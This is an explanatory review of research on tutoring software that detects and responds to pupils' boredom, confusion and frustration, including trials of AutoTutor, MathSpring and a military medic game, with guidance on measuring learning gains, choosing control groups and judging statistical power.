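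Large-scale data suggest that bored pupils do not necessarily need harder work. San Pedro, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of Affect and Knowledge from Student Interaction*, applied detectors of emotion to records of 8,454 pupils using ASSISTments and estimated how likely each pupil was to know the skill that each problem required. Boredom was about 5% more common on skills that pupils knew poorly. Frustration was most common on very hard and very easy material. San Pedro and colleagues suggest that pupils may resent easy problems they cannot skip.

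The boredom detector's agreement with human observers was weak (kappa = 0.23). It also used the same click records as the knowledge estimates, so the software itself may have produced part of the link. Even so, the pattern is a reason not to give harder work to every pupil who seems bored.

A tutor that tracks what each pupil knows can often tell whether the work is too hard or too easy. If that record is enough to justify an easier problem, the emotion detector adds nothing. It is most useful when it changes the decision, for instance by showing that a pupil who gets everything right has stopped caring.

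### Tutors that look unhappy

Comfort usually comes with a cheerful manner, and some evidence suggests that cheerfulness can hinder learning. For *Tough Love* (2009), Sullins, Craig and Graesser taught students about computers with an animated character that looked either happy or sad. Forsyth (2012), in *Positive Versus Negative Agents*, reports that the character showed its expression at the start and end of each of 12 topics, and that students with the sad character learned more. According to *Tough Love*, the expression affected only students who began with little knowledge of the subject.

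Forsyth offers a possible explanation. People often think they understand more than they do, and students may take a happy face as a sign that they are doing well and then put in less effort. If that is right, a tutor that smiles at a struggling student could mislead her without saying anything false.

Forsyth's own experiment did not reproduce the effect. Forty-eight college students discussed scientific methods with two animated characters whose wording was positive, negative or neutral, depending on the chapter. Positive characters might call the ideas "awesome", for example, and negative ones might call them "dull". For another chapter, students only read and answered questions. Students reported more pleasant feelings after the positive conversations than after the negative ones, but their learning did not differ significantly. Average scores rose from 57% to 64% with positive characters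 and from 53% to 65% with negative ones.

The two experiments are hard to reconcile, partly because one changed the character's face and the other its words. Forsyth's experiment is more informative about comfort, because the tutor changed students' mood without detectably changing what they learned. In both experiments, the researchers fixed the characters' mood in advance, so a gloomy tutor was gloomy with everyone. That is quite different from responding to one pupil's distress, and it would be rash to design sullen tutors based on *Tough Love*.

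### Matching the response to the cause

The table below combines these findings with the theory. The rows on confusion and pointless work are based partly on experiments, and the others mostly on reasoning from likely causes.

| Emotion | Likely cause | Response | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion, and still working | A new idea conflicts with what she believed | Wait briefly, then ask her to explain her reasoning | She never resolves it and becomes frustrated |
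| Confusion, and stuck | She lacks knowledge she needs | Explain the missing step and have her use it | She copies the step without thinking |
| Boredom | The work is too hard | Teach the missing skill in smaller steps | A pupil who already knows it becomes more bored |
| Boredom | The work is too easy | Offer harder problems | A pupil who has been guessing gets lost |
| Boredom | The work seems pointless | Give the task a new purpose | Stressing relevance threatens a pupil who doubts her ability |
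| Frustration | Repeated failure | Acknowledge the difficulty and give a specific hint | Sympathy without the hint leaves the error in place |
| Frustration | Too many easy problems | Let her skip ahead | She skips something she has not mastered |

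## Building a comparison that isolates the response to emotion

Suppose Ana's school wants to know whether acknowledging a pupil's frustration and then giving a hint teaches more than the hint alone. The answer will depend on what the school measures, which pupils it compares and how many take part.

### What to measure

The main outcome should be learning gain, measured with the tutor switched off. The number of problems solved during the session is a poor substitute, because more hints will produce more correct answers whether or not pupils learn from them. For example, when Ana copied the solution, her program would have recorded the problem as finished.

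A test at the end of the session partly measures what pupils still have in mind from a few minutes earlier. A second test a week or more later measures what they retained. A transfer test measures whether they can apply what they learned to a new kind of problem. Ana could expand 4(y − 5) by remembering a rule, but to work out when two phone contracts cost the same, she has to write the equation herself.

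Mood and satisfaction need separate questions because a pupil can feel calmer and still dislike the tutor. "How frustrated are you right now?" measures mood, and "Would you use this tutor again?" measures satisfaction. Mood readings taken during the session help to explain the test scores. If frustration falls and scores don't change, the response soothed pupils without improving their learning. If frustration doesn't fall either, the detector or the reply probably failed. Satisfaction ratings can't distinguish between these two cases or replace the test.

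### Normalised gain

Many trials report learning as normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that students achieved:

normalised gain = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

In Litman and Forbes-Riley's 2014 trial of ITSPOKE, students' average score rose from 50.4% before the session to 74.7% after it. They gained 24.3 of a possible 49.6 points, a normalised gain of 0.49. That average includes the students whose tutor ignored their feelings, so it shows that ITSPOKE taught physics but not that responding to emotion helped.

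The measure comes from Hake's *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, a survey of 6,542 students in 62 introductory physics courses. Hake wanted to compare courses whose students started with very different amounts of knowledge, and he calculated the gain from each course's average scores. Many researchers calculate a gain for each student and average those. PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, warns that the two methods' results can differ quite a bit in small classes.

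For example, suppose one pupil goes from 20% to 60% and another falls from 90% to 80%. Their average rises from 55% to 70%, which is a normalised gain of 0.33. Their individual gains are 0.5 and −1, which average −0.25. The second pupil lost only 10 points, but her gain is −1 because the formula divides that loss by the 10 points she had left to gain.

Normalised gain may also favour groups with high pretest scores. A class that goes from 40% to 50% has a gain of 0.17, while one that goes from 80% to 90% has a gain of 0.5 for the same ten points. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) examined the scores of 4,551 students in 89 college courses and concluded that the measure is biased in this way. However, PhysPort cites a review of published physics results that found no link between pretest scores and normalised gain. In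 a randomised trial, any bias is usually small because the groups start nearly equal. It matters more when researchers compare existing classes, or men with women.

The effect size that Nissen and colleagues prefer measures the rise from pretest to post-test, not the difference between two groups. A tutor that responds to emotion can raise scores by a full standard deviation and still teach no better than the version without emotional responses.

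### Choosing the control group

Researchers compare learners who use the emotionally responsive tutor with a control group, and the choice of control group determines what a higher score means.

| Control group | What a higher score with the responsive tutor would show |
|---|---|
| No tutor | The tutor as a whole teaches something |
| Usual lessons | The tutor as a whole teaches more than the school's current lessons |
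| The same tutor without emotional responses | Adding the responses helps, perhaps only because pupils get more help |
| The same tutor with the same extra help at random moments | Giving the help in response to the emotion works better than giving it at any other time |

Suppose pupils average 62 on the final test with the plain tutor, 65 with one that gives extra hints at random moments, and 66 with one that gives the same number of extra hints in response to frustration. The responsive tutor beats the plain one by 4 points, but 3 of those come from the extra hints and only 1 from responding to frustration.

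The school needs to test the plain tutor, which gives no extra hints, as well as the one that gives random hints. A hint at the wrong moment can interrupt a pupil who is thinking, so random hints might lower scores to 58. The responsive tutor could then easily beat the random-hint tutor while teaching no better than the plain one. IES's *mind wandering during reading* describes a project, funded by the US Institute of Education Sciences, that includes all three conditions. Some students receive prompts when their minds are probably wandering, some receive them at random points, and some receive none.

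An experiment by Pon-Barry and colleagues (2006), as described in Forbes-Riley and Litman's *Student Uncertainty*, shows why the amount of help matters. A tutor that taught damage control on ships could paraphrase a student's correct answer or remind her of something they had already discussed. One version did this only when it detected uncertainty from cues such as "um" and "I think", another did it after every answer, and a third never did. Only the version that responded after every answer significantly improved learning. Forbes-Riley and Litman attribute this result to the crude detector and the very short replies. In their own experiment with ITSPOKE, they gave one control group extra tutoring after a random 15% of correct answers.

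Another way to match the amount of help is a yoked control, in which each control learner is paired with a learner in the responsive group and gets the same help at the same points. Mills, Gregg and colleagues (2020), in *Eye-Mind reader*, used this design to test software that tracked readers' eyes during a text about soap bubbles. When a reader's eye movements suggested that her mind was wandering, the software asked her to explain the passage and sometimes to reread it. Her partner got the same questions at the same places, whether or not his mind was wandering. Mills and colleagues argue that a comparison with readers who got no questions would have been unfair, because explaining a text and recalling it both improve learning on their own.

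The researchers compared 35 pairs of readers on factual and inferential questions, immediately after reading and a week later, and found no significant difference on any of the four tests. They then dropped questions about passages that came before each pair's first interruption, because the two readers' sessions were identical until then. They still found no significant difference immediately after reading, but a week later the responsive group did better on factual questions (d = 0.35, p = .03) and inferential ones (d = 0.31, p = .04).

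Dropping those questions is reasonable, but these results came from a second analysis of four tests, and neither would stay significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. The software also may not have chosen the right moments. Readers whose minds had been wandering should have given worse explanations at first, yet the two groups' first attempts scored almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.49. Yoking may have contributed, since a dull passage can make both readers' minds wander.

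### Teachers who could or could not see the student

Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues, in *Towards an Optimal Affect-Sensitive Instructional System of Cognitive Skills*, used a Wizard-of-Oz study to ask whether teachers teach better when they can see the student's face. They randomly assigned 66 undergraduates at Virginia State University, 51 of them women and all of them African American, to one of three conditions:

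- **One-to-one:** a trainer sat beside the student, and the two could talk.
- **Seeing:** a hidden trainer ran the software from another room while watching live video of the student's face and upper body.
- **Blind:** a hidden trainer ran the software and saw only what the student did on the screen.

The students practised Set, a card game on an iPad in which players find three cards that are all the same or all different in each of several features, such as shape and colour. The trainer could change the difficulty, give a hint, play a recorded message of encouragement, or switch to one of two easier games as a break. Training lasted about 30 minutes. Before and after it, students had two minutes to make as many valid sets as they could. In the two hidden-trainer conditions, the researchers told students that the teacher was automatic, and none of those they interviewed afterwards had suspected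 a human.

Whitehill and colleagues worked out beforehand what each result would mean. If all three groups learned equally, teaching this game well would depend on tracking learners' skill, not their feelings. If the one-to-one group learned more than the seeing group, a person's presence would matter. If the seeing group learned more than the blind group, sensitivity to emotion would matter.

The seeing group improved most, followed by the one-to-one group and then the blind group, but these differences were not statistically significant. In a talk of the same title, Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues (2012) reported a trend towards larger gains with seeing trainers than with blind ones (p = .09). They interpreted the pattern as support for sensitivity to emotion but said the differences were "not as strong as we had hoped".

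The trend is weak evidence. With about 22 students per group, the study was likely to detect only a very large effect, about 0.85 standard deviations. It also tested more than emotion, because video shows whether a student is looking at the screen or reaching for a card. In the talk, Whitehill and colleagues effectively define affect as any information from the video that is useful for teaching. Trainers could give as much help as they liked, so those who saw a student struggling may have given more hints. A fairer test would have fixed the number of hints, or had trainers without video copy the timing of those with it.

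Students who smiled more learned less. Software rated how strongly students smiled, and each student's average rating correlated with learning at −0.34 (p < 0.05). In the recordings, one student smiled after the trainer gave her all three cards of a set, and another smiled when a buzzer marked a mistake. A student who was scoring quickly hardly changed her expression. Whitehill and colleagues suggest that the smiles showed embarrassment more than achievement. They warn that they had not fully checked the smile detector against human judgements of these videos, and that such software was known to be less reliable on dark skin. Even so, a tutor that treated every smile as a sign of success might have moved some of these students to harder cards when they were confused.

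### Encouragement and the choice to continue

In *Experimentally Augmenting an Intelligent Tutoring System with Human-Supplied Capabilities*, Aist, Kort and colleagues (2002) added human encouragement to the Reading Tutor, a program that listens to children read aloud. A person in another room watched each child and could play messages such as "You're doing fine." Each child had one session with these messages and one without, and the researchers varied which came first. After each part of a session, the program let the child continue or quit.

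Children completed more parts when they got encouragement. Aist and colleagues reasoned that more time reading ought to improve learning, but Whitehill and colleagues report no statistically significant increase in learning in the experiment. They also point out that it did not test whether the helper needed to see the child. The same messages might have worked if a helper had chosen them based only on the child's mistakes.

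Giving every child both versions is an efficient way to study persistence, because a patient child is patient in both sessions. Learning is harder to study this way, since what a child learns in the first session stays with her in the second, and the earlier encouragement may still affect her too.

An automated follow-up did not reproduce the gain in persistence. Mostow, Beck and Valeri (2003), in *Can Automated Emotional Scaffolding Affect Student Persistence?*, tested a simple form of encouragement with 348 children, from kindergarten to fourth grade, in 5,965 trials. On average, children chose the same number of tasks with or without encouragement. Because of a design flaw, they spent longer on each task when they were encouraged, so measuring persistence in minutes would have shown a gain even though the number of tasks did not increase. Mostow and colleagues suspect that children judged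 their effort by the number of tasks.

### How many learners a trial needs

A trial's power is the chance that it gives a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, the level that Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, used in his tables of sample sizes. For two equal groups and the usual 0.05 cut-off, the number of learners needed in each group is roughly

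n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the cut-off for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a small effect of d = 0.2, the formula gives about 392 learners per group, and *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test*, a table from the Cambridge research unit MRC CBU, gives 393. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of learners needed. If attention to feelings raises scores by only 1 point, with a standard deviation of 16 as in the example with random hints, the school would need about 4,000 pupils per group.

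A trial with 42 learners per group reliably detects only effects of about d = 0.6 or larger. If the true effect is 0.2, the trial has about a 15% chance of producing a significant result, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the responses don't work. A significant result would exaggerate the effect, because with groups this small the measured effect must be at least 0.43 to reach significance, more than twice the true size. Journals and conferences that favour significant results will therefore make emotionally responsive tutors look better than they are.

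Simulations in the textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?* show how much the averages of small groups vary. With a true effect of 0.3, the averages of groups of 10 or 20 overlap considerably with those of groups that got no benefit. The averages become more stable at about 80 per group and fairly accurate at 320.

Pretests can reduce the number of learners needed. If pretest and post-test scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the pretest removes about half of the variation in the final scores, so the trial needs about 200 learners per group instead of 393. Randomising whole classes increases the number needed, because classmates share a teacher and tend to score alike. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With classes of 25 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 3.4, and 393 becomes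 about 1,340 learners per group, or 53 classes. A trial with only one class in each group is very weak, even if the classes are large.

### How subgroup tests produce false findings

When a trial finds no overall effect, researchers often check whether the tutor helped particular kinds of learner. Each test of a useless response has a 5% chance of a false positive. With k independent tests, the chance of at least one is

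1 − 0.95ᵏ

With a cut-off of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 19% for four independent tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. A researcher who splits learners by gender, prior knowledge, age, confidence and interest, and looks at both immediate and delayed scores, makes ten comparisons. The simplest correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so with ten tests a result would need a p-value below 0.005.

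To find out whether responses help girls more than boys, the school also needs a much larger sample. It has to estimate the effect in each half of the sample and subtract one from the other, which combines the errors in both estimates. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between girls and boys therefore takes four times as many pupils as detecting an overall effect of 0.2, or about 1,570 per group. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many participants do we have to include in properly powered experiments?*, warns that comparing separate groups, or testing for interactions of this kind, can take 100, 200 or more participants, even when the effect is as large as 0.4.

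ITSPOKE's results for men and women came from much smaller groups. In the 2014 trial, 28 men used three versions of the tutor, with 7 to 11 men per version. Litman and Forbes-Riley had predicted that the effect would depend on gender, which makes the result more credible than one found by searching the data afterward. But they did not predict which gender would benefit, and in their earlier Wizard-of-Oz experiment only women had learned more. The two experiments do not directly contradict each other, because the earlier tutor responded to uncertainty and the men's gain in 2014 came mainly from responses to disengagement. Men and women may need different responses, or the differences may have arisen by chance in small groups. Only a new trial, with the direction of the effect predicted in advance, could distinguish these explanations.

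### Quasi-experiments and missing pupils

If a school can't randomise and compares a volunteer teacher's class with another, the volunteer may be more enthusiastic than the other teacher, and her pupils may have started with higher scores. Adjusting for the pretest allows for their higher scores but not for her enthusiasm. Events during the trial can also differ between the classes, for example if only one revises for an exam.

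Selecting pupils because they are struggling creates another problem, regression to the mean. Some pupils who do badly in September are having a bad day and will do better next time even without help. If scores on two tests correlate at 0.7, a group that averages 20 points below the rest of the school on the first test will average about 14 points below on the second. A tutor who had no effect would therefore seem to have raised their scores by 6 points. A control group chosen in the same way would show the same rise.

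Letting pupils decide whether to use the tutor is even worse, because those who keep using it are probably motivated or already doing well.

Random assignment solves these problems at the start of a trial, but they can return when pupils drop out. If encouragement keeps struggling pupils working to the end, as it led the children in Aist's study to continue, the responsive group will include weak pupils who would have quit the plain tutor. Its average score could then be lower than the other group's, even if every pupil in it learned more than they would have with the plain tutor. Researchers should try to test everyone they assigned, including pupils who stopped using the tutor.

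Of the 113 people in Mills and colleagues' experiment, 91 took the delayed test, but the researchers could analyse only 70 because they needed complete pairs. Mills and colleagues say that the yoked design protects their conclusions from this loss. The design ensured that both members of a pair got the same questions, but the people who came back from one group may still have differed from those who came back from the other.

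### A checklist for reading a trial

- **Test:** Did learners take equivalent tests before and after, without help? Did the researchers also test them later, or on unfamiliar problems?
- **Effect:** Is the headline figure a difference between groups, or only a rise from pretest to post-test?
- **Control group:** Did the control group use the same tutor and get as much help? If not, the extra help may explain the result.
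- **Detection:** Did software or a hidden person judge the emotion? A person's success shows what might be possible, but a school will have to rely on the software.
- **Assignment:** Did chance decide who got which tutor? If it assigned whole classes, how many were there?
- **Size:** Does the confidence interval rule out a worthwhile benefit? If not, "no significant difference" leaves the question open.
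- **Losses:** How many learners in each group took the final test, compared with the number who started?
- **Subgroups:** How many did the researchers check, and did they name the group and the direction of the effect beforehand?
- **Feelings:** Do the researchers report mood, satisfaction and test scores separately?

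## Trials of tutors that offer sympathy and encouragement

The standard version of AutoTutor follows rules that choose its next remark based on what the student seems to know. Affective AutoTutor adds rules for responding to boredom, confusion and frustration, which it detects from the conversation and the student's movements and face. D'Mello and colleagues explain that its designers based the replies on theories of politeness, empathy and how people explain failure, and on advice from expert human tutors. The tutor might tell a mildly bored student that "this stuff can be kind of dull sometimes" and say it will help her through it. It might tell a confused student that the material is to blame, then add, "Just keep going and I am sure you will get it." Its animated face and synthesised voice show a matching emotion, because people tend to pick up the feelings of those around them.

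### Gains for beginners and losses for others

To test these replies, the AutoTutor researchers randomly assigned 84 learners to the affective or the plain version for two 30-minute sessions. Learners who started with little knowledge of the subject learned more from the affective version in the second session, while those who started with more knowledge learned less from it in the first. Learning gains rose between sessions in the affective group but stayed the same in the plain group, and the affective group also did better on later transfer tests. D'Mello and colleagues conclude that the emotional responses improved learning, but only for students with low prior knowledge.

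Whitehill and colleagues summarise the same trial less favourably in their 2012 talk. They report that the affective tutor was significantly less effective than the plain one on the first day, without limiting this to any kind of learner. On the second day it was slightly but not statistically significantly more effective.

Both summaries can be correct. Suppose half of the learners were beginners. If the sympathetic replies set the other half back by a full standard deviation in the first session and had no effect on beginners, the average loss would be 0.5 standard deviations, which a trial of this size could detect. If the replies then helped beginners by 0.7 standard deviations in the second session and had no effect on the others, the average gain would be 0.35, which would not be statistically significant.

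A teacher who gives the tutor to a whole class gets the average effect. On Whitehill and colleagues' account, a mixed class would probably have learned no more in the hour from the affective tutor than from the plain one, although the transfer scores favour the affective tutor. The rise between sessions is also weaker evidence for the affective tutor if its group started behind, because part of the rise may be recovery from a poor first session.

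The one good result and one bad one could easily have come from chance, because splitting 84 learners by prior knowledge and by session gives four comparisons with only about 20 learners on each side. The pattern does have a sensible explanation, since a beginner who has been struggling for half an hour may be glad of reassurance, while a student who understands the material has little use for it and is interrupted by it. Even if beginners did benefit, the trial can't show that the tutor needed to detect their feelings, because no group got the same kind words at random moments.

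### A companion that mirrors the child

Burleson and Picard's *Evidence for Gender Specific Approaches* studied children aged 11 to 13 as they worked on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. An animated companion appeared on the screen, and for some children its behaviour did not depend on how they felt.

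For some of the children, sensors recorded facial expression, posture, skin conductance (which rises with arousal) and how hard the child gripped the mouse. The character adopted a similar expression and posture four seconds later. It swayed more when the child squeezed the mouse, and its skin reddened when the child became more aroused. For the other children, the character also moved as a companion might, but its movements came from recordings based on average participants in pilot studies.

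Burleson and Picard also varied what the character said. In one version it told children that the mind is like a muscle that gets stronger with effort. In the other it talked about the puzzle without trying to motivate them or discuss their feelings. Combining the two kinds of movement with the two kinds of talk gave four groups.

D'Mello and colleagues report that the mirroring and the supportive talk, alone or combined, had no significant effect on perseverance, frustration, motivation or the children's bond with the character. When Burleson and Picard analyzed girls and boys separately, girls who got both reported less frustration than girls who got only one. Each of these subgroups had only seven or eight children, and D'Mello and colleagues say the finding needs a larger replication. They also count 61 children in the trial, while Burleson and Picard's abstract gives 76, possibly because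 some children dropped out of the analysis.

D'Mello and colleagues suggest that the learning gains from such strategies may be particularly large for young girls. This claim goes beyond the evidence they describe, because none of the outcomes they name is a test of learning. At most, the trial suggests that such a companion might make some girls less frustrated with a hard puzzle.

Other small trials also do not show whether learning improved. In one that D'Mello and colleagues describe, 13 people preferred a memory game that varied its acknowledgements according to their tone of voice. In two others, pupils using ASSISTments for homework watched videos in which teachers stressed the value of a difficult exercise and the importance of effort. The videos made pupils' feelings slightly more positive in the trial with 24 pupils, and raised the share of homework completed in the trial with 60.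 Finishing homework may well lead to learning, but these results do not show that it did.

### Encouraging frustrated cadets

*Detecting and Addressing Frustration in a Serious Game for Military Training* (DeFalco, Rowe and colleagues, 2017) measured learning and compared several kinds of encouragement. The participants were cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point who played TC3Sim, a game in which the player is a combat medic treating wounded soldiers, sometimes under fire.

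DeFalco and colleagues first built a frustration detector from the records of 119 cadets, using trained observers' notes as labels. It relied mainly on events in the game, such as the casualty's pulse and blood pressure worsening or the player being out of cover. It agreed poorly with the observers (kappa = 0.105), although it scored a frustrated moment higher than a calm one about 69% of the time. The researchers expected false alarms, so they chose messages that would do little harm to a cadet who was not frustrated.

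In the main experiment, in 2015, the researchers tried to frustrate the cadets. Each cadet played five scenarios, and in two of them the casualty soon died whatever the player did. When the detector signalled frustration, the game showed a message, at most once per scenario. The researchers randomly assigned which kind of message each cadet got. The table shows the average scores on a 20-question test before and after the game.

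| Message | Cadets | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of the skill, such as survival rates with tourniquets | 26 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 0.6 |
| Army identity, such as a quotation from General Patton | 26 | 13.9 | 14.2 | 0.3 |
| Belief in one's own ability, such as "Difficult doesn't mean impossible" | 24 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 1.2 |
| Neutral facts about the history of battlefield medicine | 25 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 0.7 |
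| None | 23 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 0.4 |

DeFalco and colleagues report that messages about ability raised learning significantly more than neutral facts (p = .002) or no messages (p = .007). Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparison with neutral facts is better than AutoTutor's comparison because the facts interrupted cadets in the same way and at the same kind of moment as the encouraging messages, so any benefit over them would have to come from the content of the encouraging messages.

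But the difference between those two groups was only half a question, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The published p-values come from a model that adjusts for how often the detector flagged each cadet and lets the effect of the messages vary with that number. Comparing the groups' gains directly would give weaker evidence, with a p-value of about 0.26 against neutral facts and 0.09 against no messages if cadets' scores before and after correlated at 0.7. The adjustment is also open to question, because the detector counted frustration during the game, when earlier messages could already have affected it.

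The messages had no obvious effect on frustration. The detector flagged it 6.3 times per cadet in the group that got messages about ability, 6.3 times in the group that got neutral facts and 6.7 times in the group that got no messages. The detector relied so heavily on the casualty's state that it might have missed a calmer player, but the result does not support the idea that the messages helped cadets by soothing them. DeFalco and colleagues say that the mechanism is uncertain and that the messages may have led cadets to try harder.

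DeFalco and colleagues also found that the effect of messages about the value of the skill depended on "grit", a questionnaire measure of perseverance. Eight cadets with low grit gained 2.5 points on average, while 18 with high grit lost 0.2. They suggest that determined cadets may have found the messages unnecessary or annoying. This resembles the AutoTutor result, in which emotional responses helped beginners and held back those who knew more, but the low-grit group had only eight people, so the finding needs to be tested in another trial.

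The 2016 follow-up did not reproduce the benefit. All the cadets were supposed to get the messages about ability, which had worked best. The game-based detector triggered the messages for one group. A detector that tracked posture with a camera was meant to trigger them for a second group, but it never signalled frustration, so those cadets got no messages. A third group got them on a fixed schedule, at the average times from the earlier experiment. Among the 90 cadets whom DeFalco and colleagues analysed, the groups did not differ significantly in learning (p = .59) or in how often observers saw frustration (p = .35).

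DeFalco and colleagues accept that this may be a failed replication. They also note that cadets played three scenarios instead of five, so they were probably less frustrated and had fewer chances to get a message. Both explanations are plausible, and with about 30 cadets per group, the follow-up could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in the first experiment.

The detector triggered a message for almost every cadet in the second and third scenarios, at about the same times as the fixed schedule did. When a task frustrates nearly everyone at the same point, a designer can put the encouragement there and leave out the detector.

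### MathSpring's learning companions

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst have spent more than twenty years developing a maths tutor called MathSpring, formerly Wayang Outpost. It sets problems like those in state tests, gives spoken hints and animated examples, and adjusts the difficulty according to the student's mistakes, use of hints and time spent. According to WestEd's *An Efficacy Study of the MathSpring Personalized Learning System*, the tutor also detects frustration, anxiety and boredom from students' performance and behaviour. It responds through "learning companions", animated characters who offer emotional support.

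A companion looks like a fellow student. It sits at its own desk, appears to work on the same problem, and speaks when a new problem appears or after the student has answered. It has about 50 messages, including that effort matters and that nobody is simply born good at maths. It praises a student who has worked hard even if her answer is wrong, and it ignores or seems unimpressed by a correct answer that took no effort. A companion like this would not have praised Ana when she copied the solution from the screen.

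The developers took this approach from the psychologist Carol Dweck, who argues that students praised for effort are more likely to see intelligence as something they can improve. She also argues that praising students for being clever leads them to avoid hard problems that might show they are not.

Education Week (2009) reported that students who used the tutor for a week had a 10 percent higher pass rate on state tests than peers who spent the same time in ordinary geometry classes. The figure came from Beverly Woolf, a leader of the project, which had tested the tutor in one high school and two schools of education. It compares the whole tutor with ordinary lessons, so the hints or the choice of problems, rather than the companions, could account for the difference.

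In *Gender Matters*, Arroyo, Woolf and colleagues (2010) tested the companions themselves. They randomly assigned 100 high school students to use the tutor with or without a companion, which was either male or female. In this trial the companions responded to the tutor's estimate of students' effort, not to their emotions. Students also reported their feelings to the tutor, but only for data collection.

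The companions made many students feel better. Low-achieving students with a companion reported positive feelings nearly twice as often as those without one. Girls with the female companion reported much less frustration than girls with no companion (d = 0.99). The same character made no difference to boys' frustration, and boys were more excited about solving problems when they had no companion.

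Arroyo and colleagues could compare several emotions by student gender, character gender and earlier achievement, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The drop in girls' frustration is more credible than most because it was large and Burleson and Picard had found something similar. However, Burleson worked on both projects, and no independent team has confirmed the finding yet.

Students' maths scores rose after they used the tutor, but they rose about as much without a companion as with one. DeFalco and colleagues likewise summarise the 2010 report as finding less frustration, more interest, less guessing and hint abuse, and no effect on learning. Students with a companion tended to spend longer on problems for which they had asked for hints. The developers regard this as a sign of more productive work, but the difference was not statistically significant, and any extra effort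 did not show up in test scores.

Other experiments with the tutor help to show what did and didn't change learning:

- **Progress charts and tips.** In a study of 88 students, some saw a chart of their recent performance or a study tip after every six problems. Their scores rose by 9 percentage points, while students who used the tutor without charts and tips did not improve. The charts appeared on a fixed schedule and took no account of emotion.
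- **A friendlier help button.** Researchers gave some of 97 middle school students a button labelled "Work Together" in place of one labelled "Help", and encouraged them to treat the tutor's character as a teammate. These students asked for more hints but learned no more.
- **A response to boredom.** When students reported being bored or unexcited, the tutor was supposed to invite them to look at their progress and choose what to do next. Students almost never reported boredom, so the tutor almost never made the offer, and the experiment could not test whether it helped.

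The developers also tested the whole product over a school year. The 2012 study included 198 students at one Massachusetts school, where about half of the maths classes used the tutor roughly once a month. Seventh graders who used it averaged 244.8 on the state test, against 239.5 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .14). Students who used the tutor made significantly larger gains on the algebra part of another test (d = 0.38), but the study involved few classes and several measures.

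It was still unclear how much the emotional features of AutoTutor or Wayang Outpost helped, as Whitehill and colleagues had noted in their earlier paper. Answering that question for schools required a much larger trial.

### A year with 64 teachers

WestEd, a US research organisation, ran the MathSpring trial with federal funding. Its *Personalized Affective Math Learning Study (PALS)* describes a plan to include 80 sixth-grade teachers and about 4,000 students in 40 Massachusetts schools. Half the teachers would use MathSpring and the other half would teach as usual.

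The trial was smaller than planned. The Institute of Education Sciences' *An Efficacy Study of the MathSpring Personalized Learning System*, a summary by the trial's funder, reports that WestEd recruited 80 fifth- and sixth-grade teachers over three rounds and that 64 of them participated. Teachers within each school were randomly assigned to use MathSpring or not. This design was sensible because both groups of classes had the same school policies and drew pupils from the same neighbourhood. WestEd also registered its plans in advance, which limited its freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

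Teachers who got MathSpring also got training and a dashboard showing each student's progress. They used the tutor to supplement their lessons for a full school year. The other teachers kept their existing methods, including any other software they already had. Woolf and Arroyo, who had developed the tutor, were co-principal investigators of the trial, though its results did not favour MathSpring.

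The main measure was the state maths test, and a second maths test measured readiness for the next grade. Students also answered questions about their interest in maths, their attitudes and whether they believed ability could grow. The analysis compared the two groups, adjusted for earlier achievement and accounted for classmates sharing a teacher.

Students who used MathSpring did not score significantly higher on either maths test. The trial also found no significant difference in their approach to learning or in their attitudes and feelings towards maths. The effect did not differ detectably between demographic groups, or between students with high and low earlier achievement. This was disappointing because low-achieving students had seemed to gain most from companions in the trial with 100 students.

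The funder's summary gives no effect sizes or confidence intervals, so it doesn't show how large a benefit the trial could rule out. For a rough estimate, suppose there were 32 teachers and about 960 students in each group, a tenth of the variation in scores lay between classes, and earlier scores explained half of the variation. The 95% confidence interval would then extend about 0.12 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The trial would have had a good chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations but would often have missed a gain of 0.1.

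A gain of 0.1 standard deviations can be worth having. In a trial of another online maths program, also led by Mingyu Feng, students who used the program scored that much higher, according to the Overdeck Family Foundation, a US education funder. With the program, 21.5% of students reached the proficient level, compared with 15.8% without it. MathSpring cost about $48 more per student than usual lessons, so even a gain that small would be good value if real. The WestEd trial makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out one of this size.

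### Why MathSpring may have made no difference

Students used MathSpring very little, for an average of 190 minutes (median 150, range 2 to 978). Spread over a 36-week school year, 190 minutes is about five minutes a week. Using any maths software for so little time would be unlikely to raise state test scores much.

Yet students' total time on the tutor was not far below that in the developers' own classroom studies, which typically lasted 200 to 250 minutes over four or five sessions. Low use therefore can't fully explain why the earlier results looked better. The gap between practice and test may have mattered more. In several earlier studies, students used the tutor over a few days and took the state test one to four weeks later, while the practice was still fresh. In the WestEd trial, a student might have finished most of her practice months before the test.

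The pandemic may also have disrupted the trial. The project began in July 2019 and planned a practice year followed by three years of trial classes. On that schedule, much of the classroom work took place while schools faced closures, absences and lost learning. Because WestEd randomised teachers within schools, these disruptions would have affected both groups, so they would not have made MathSpring look worse than it was. But they could have led teachers to use it less and made scores vary more for reasons unrelated to the tutor. They may also help explain why 16 of the 80 teachers did not take part. If teachers left after learning which group they were in, the two groups may no longer have been equivalent.

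Alternatively, the emotional support may have been too weak to matter even when students got it. A companion offers only a sentence or two at a time. Lehman found that rewording encouragement of that length made no detectable difference to learning, and in the trial with 100 students, the companions did not raise scores even though students had plenty of time with them. If the support was too weak, more time with MathSpring could still raise scores by giving students more maths practice, but the companions would contribute little to the improvement.

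### Better scores in high-use classes

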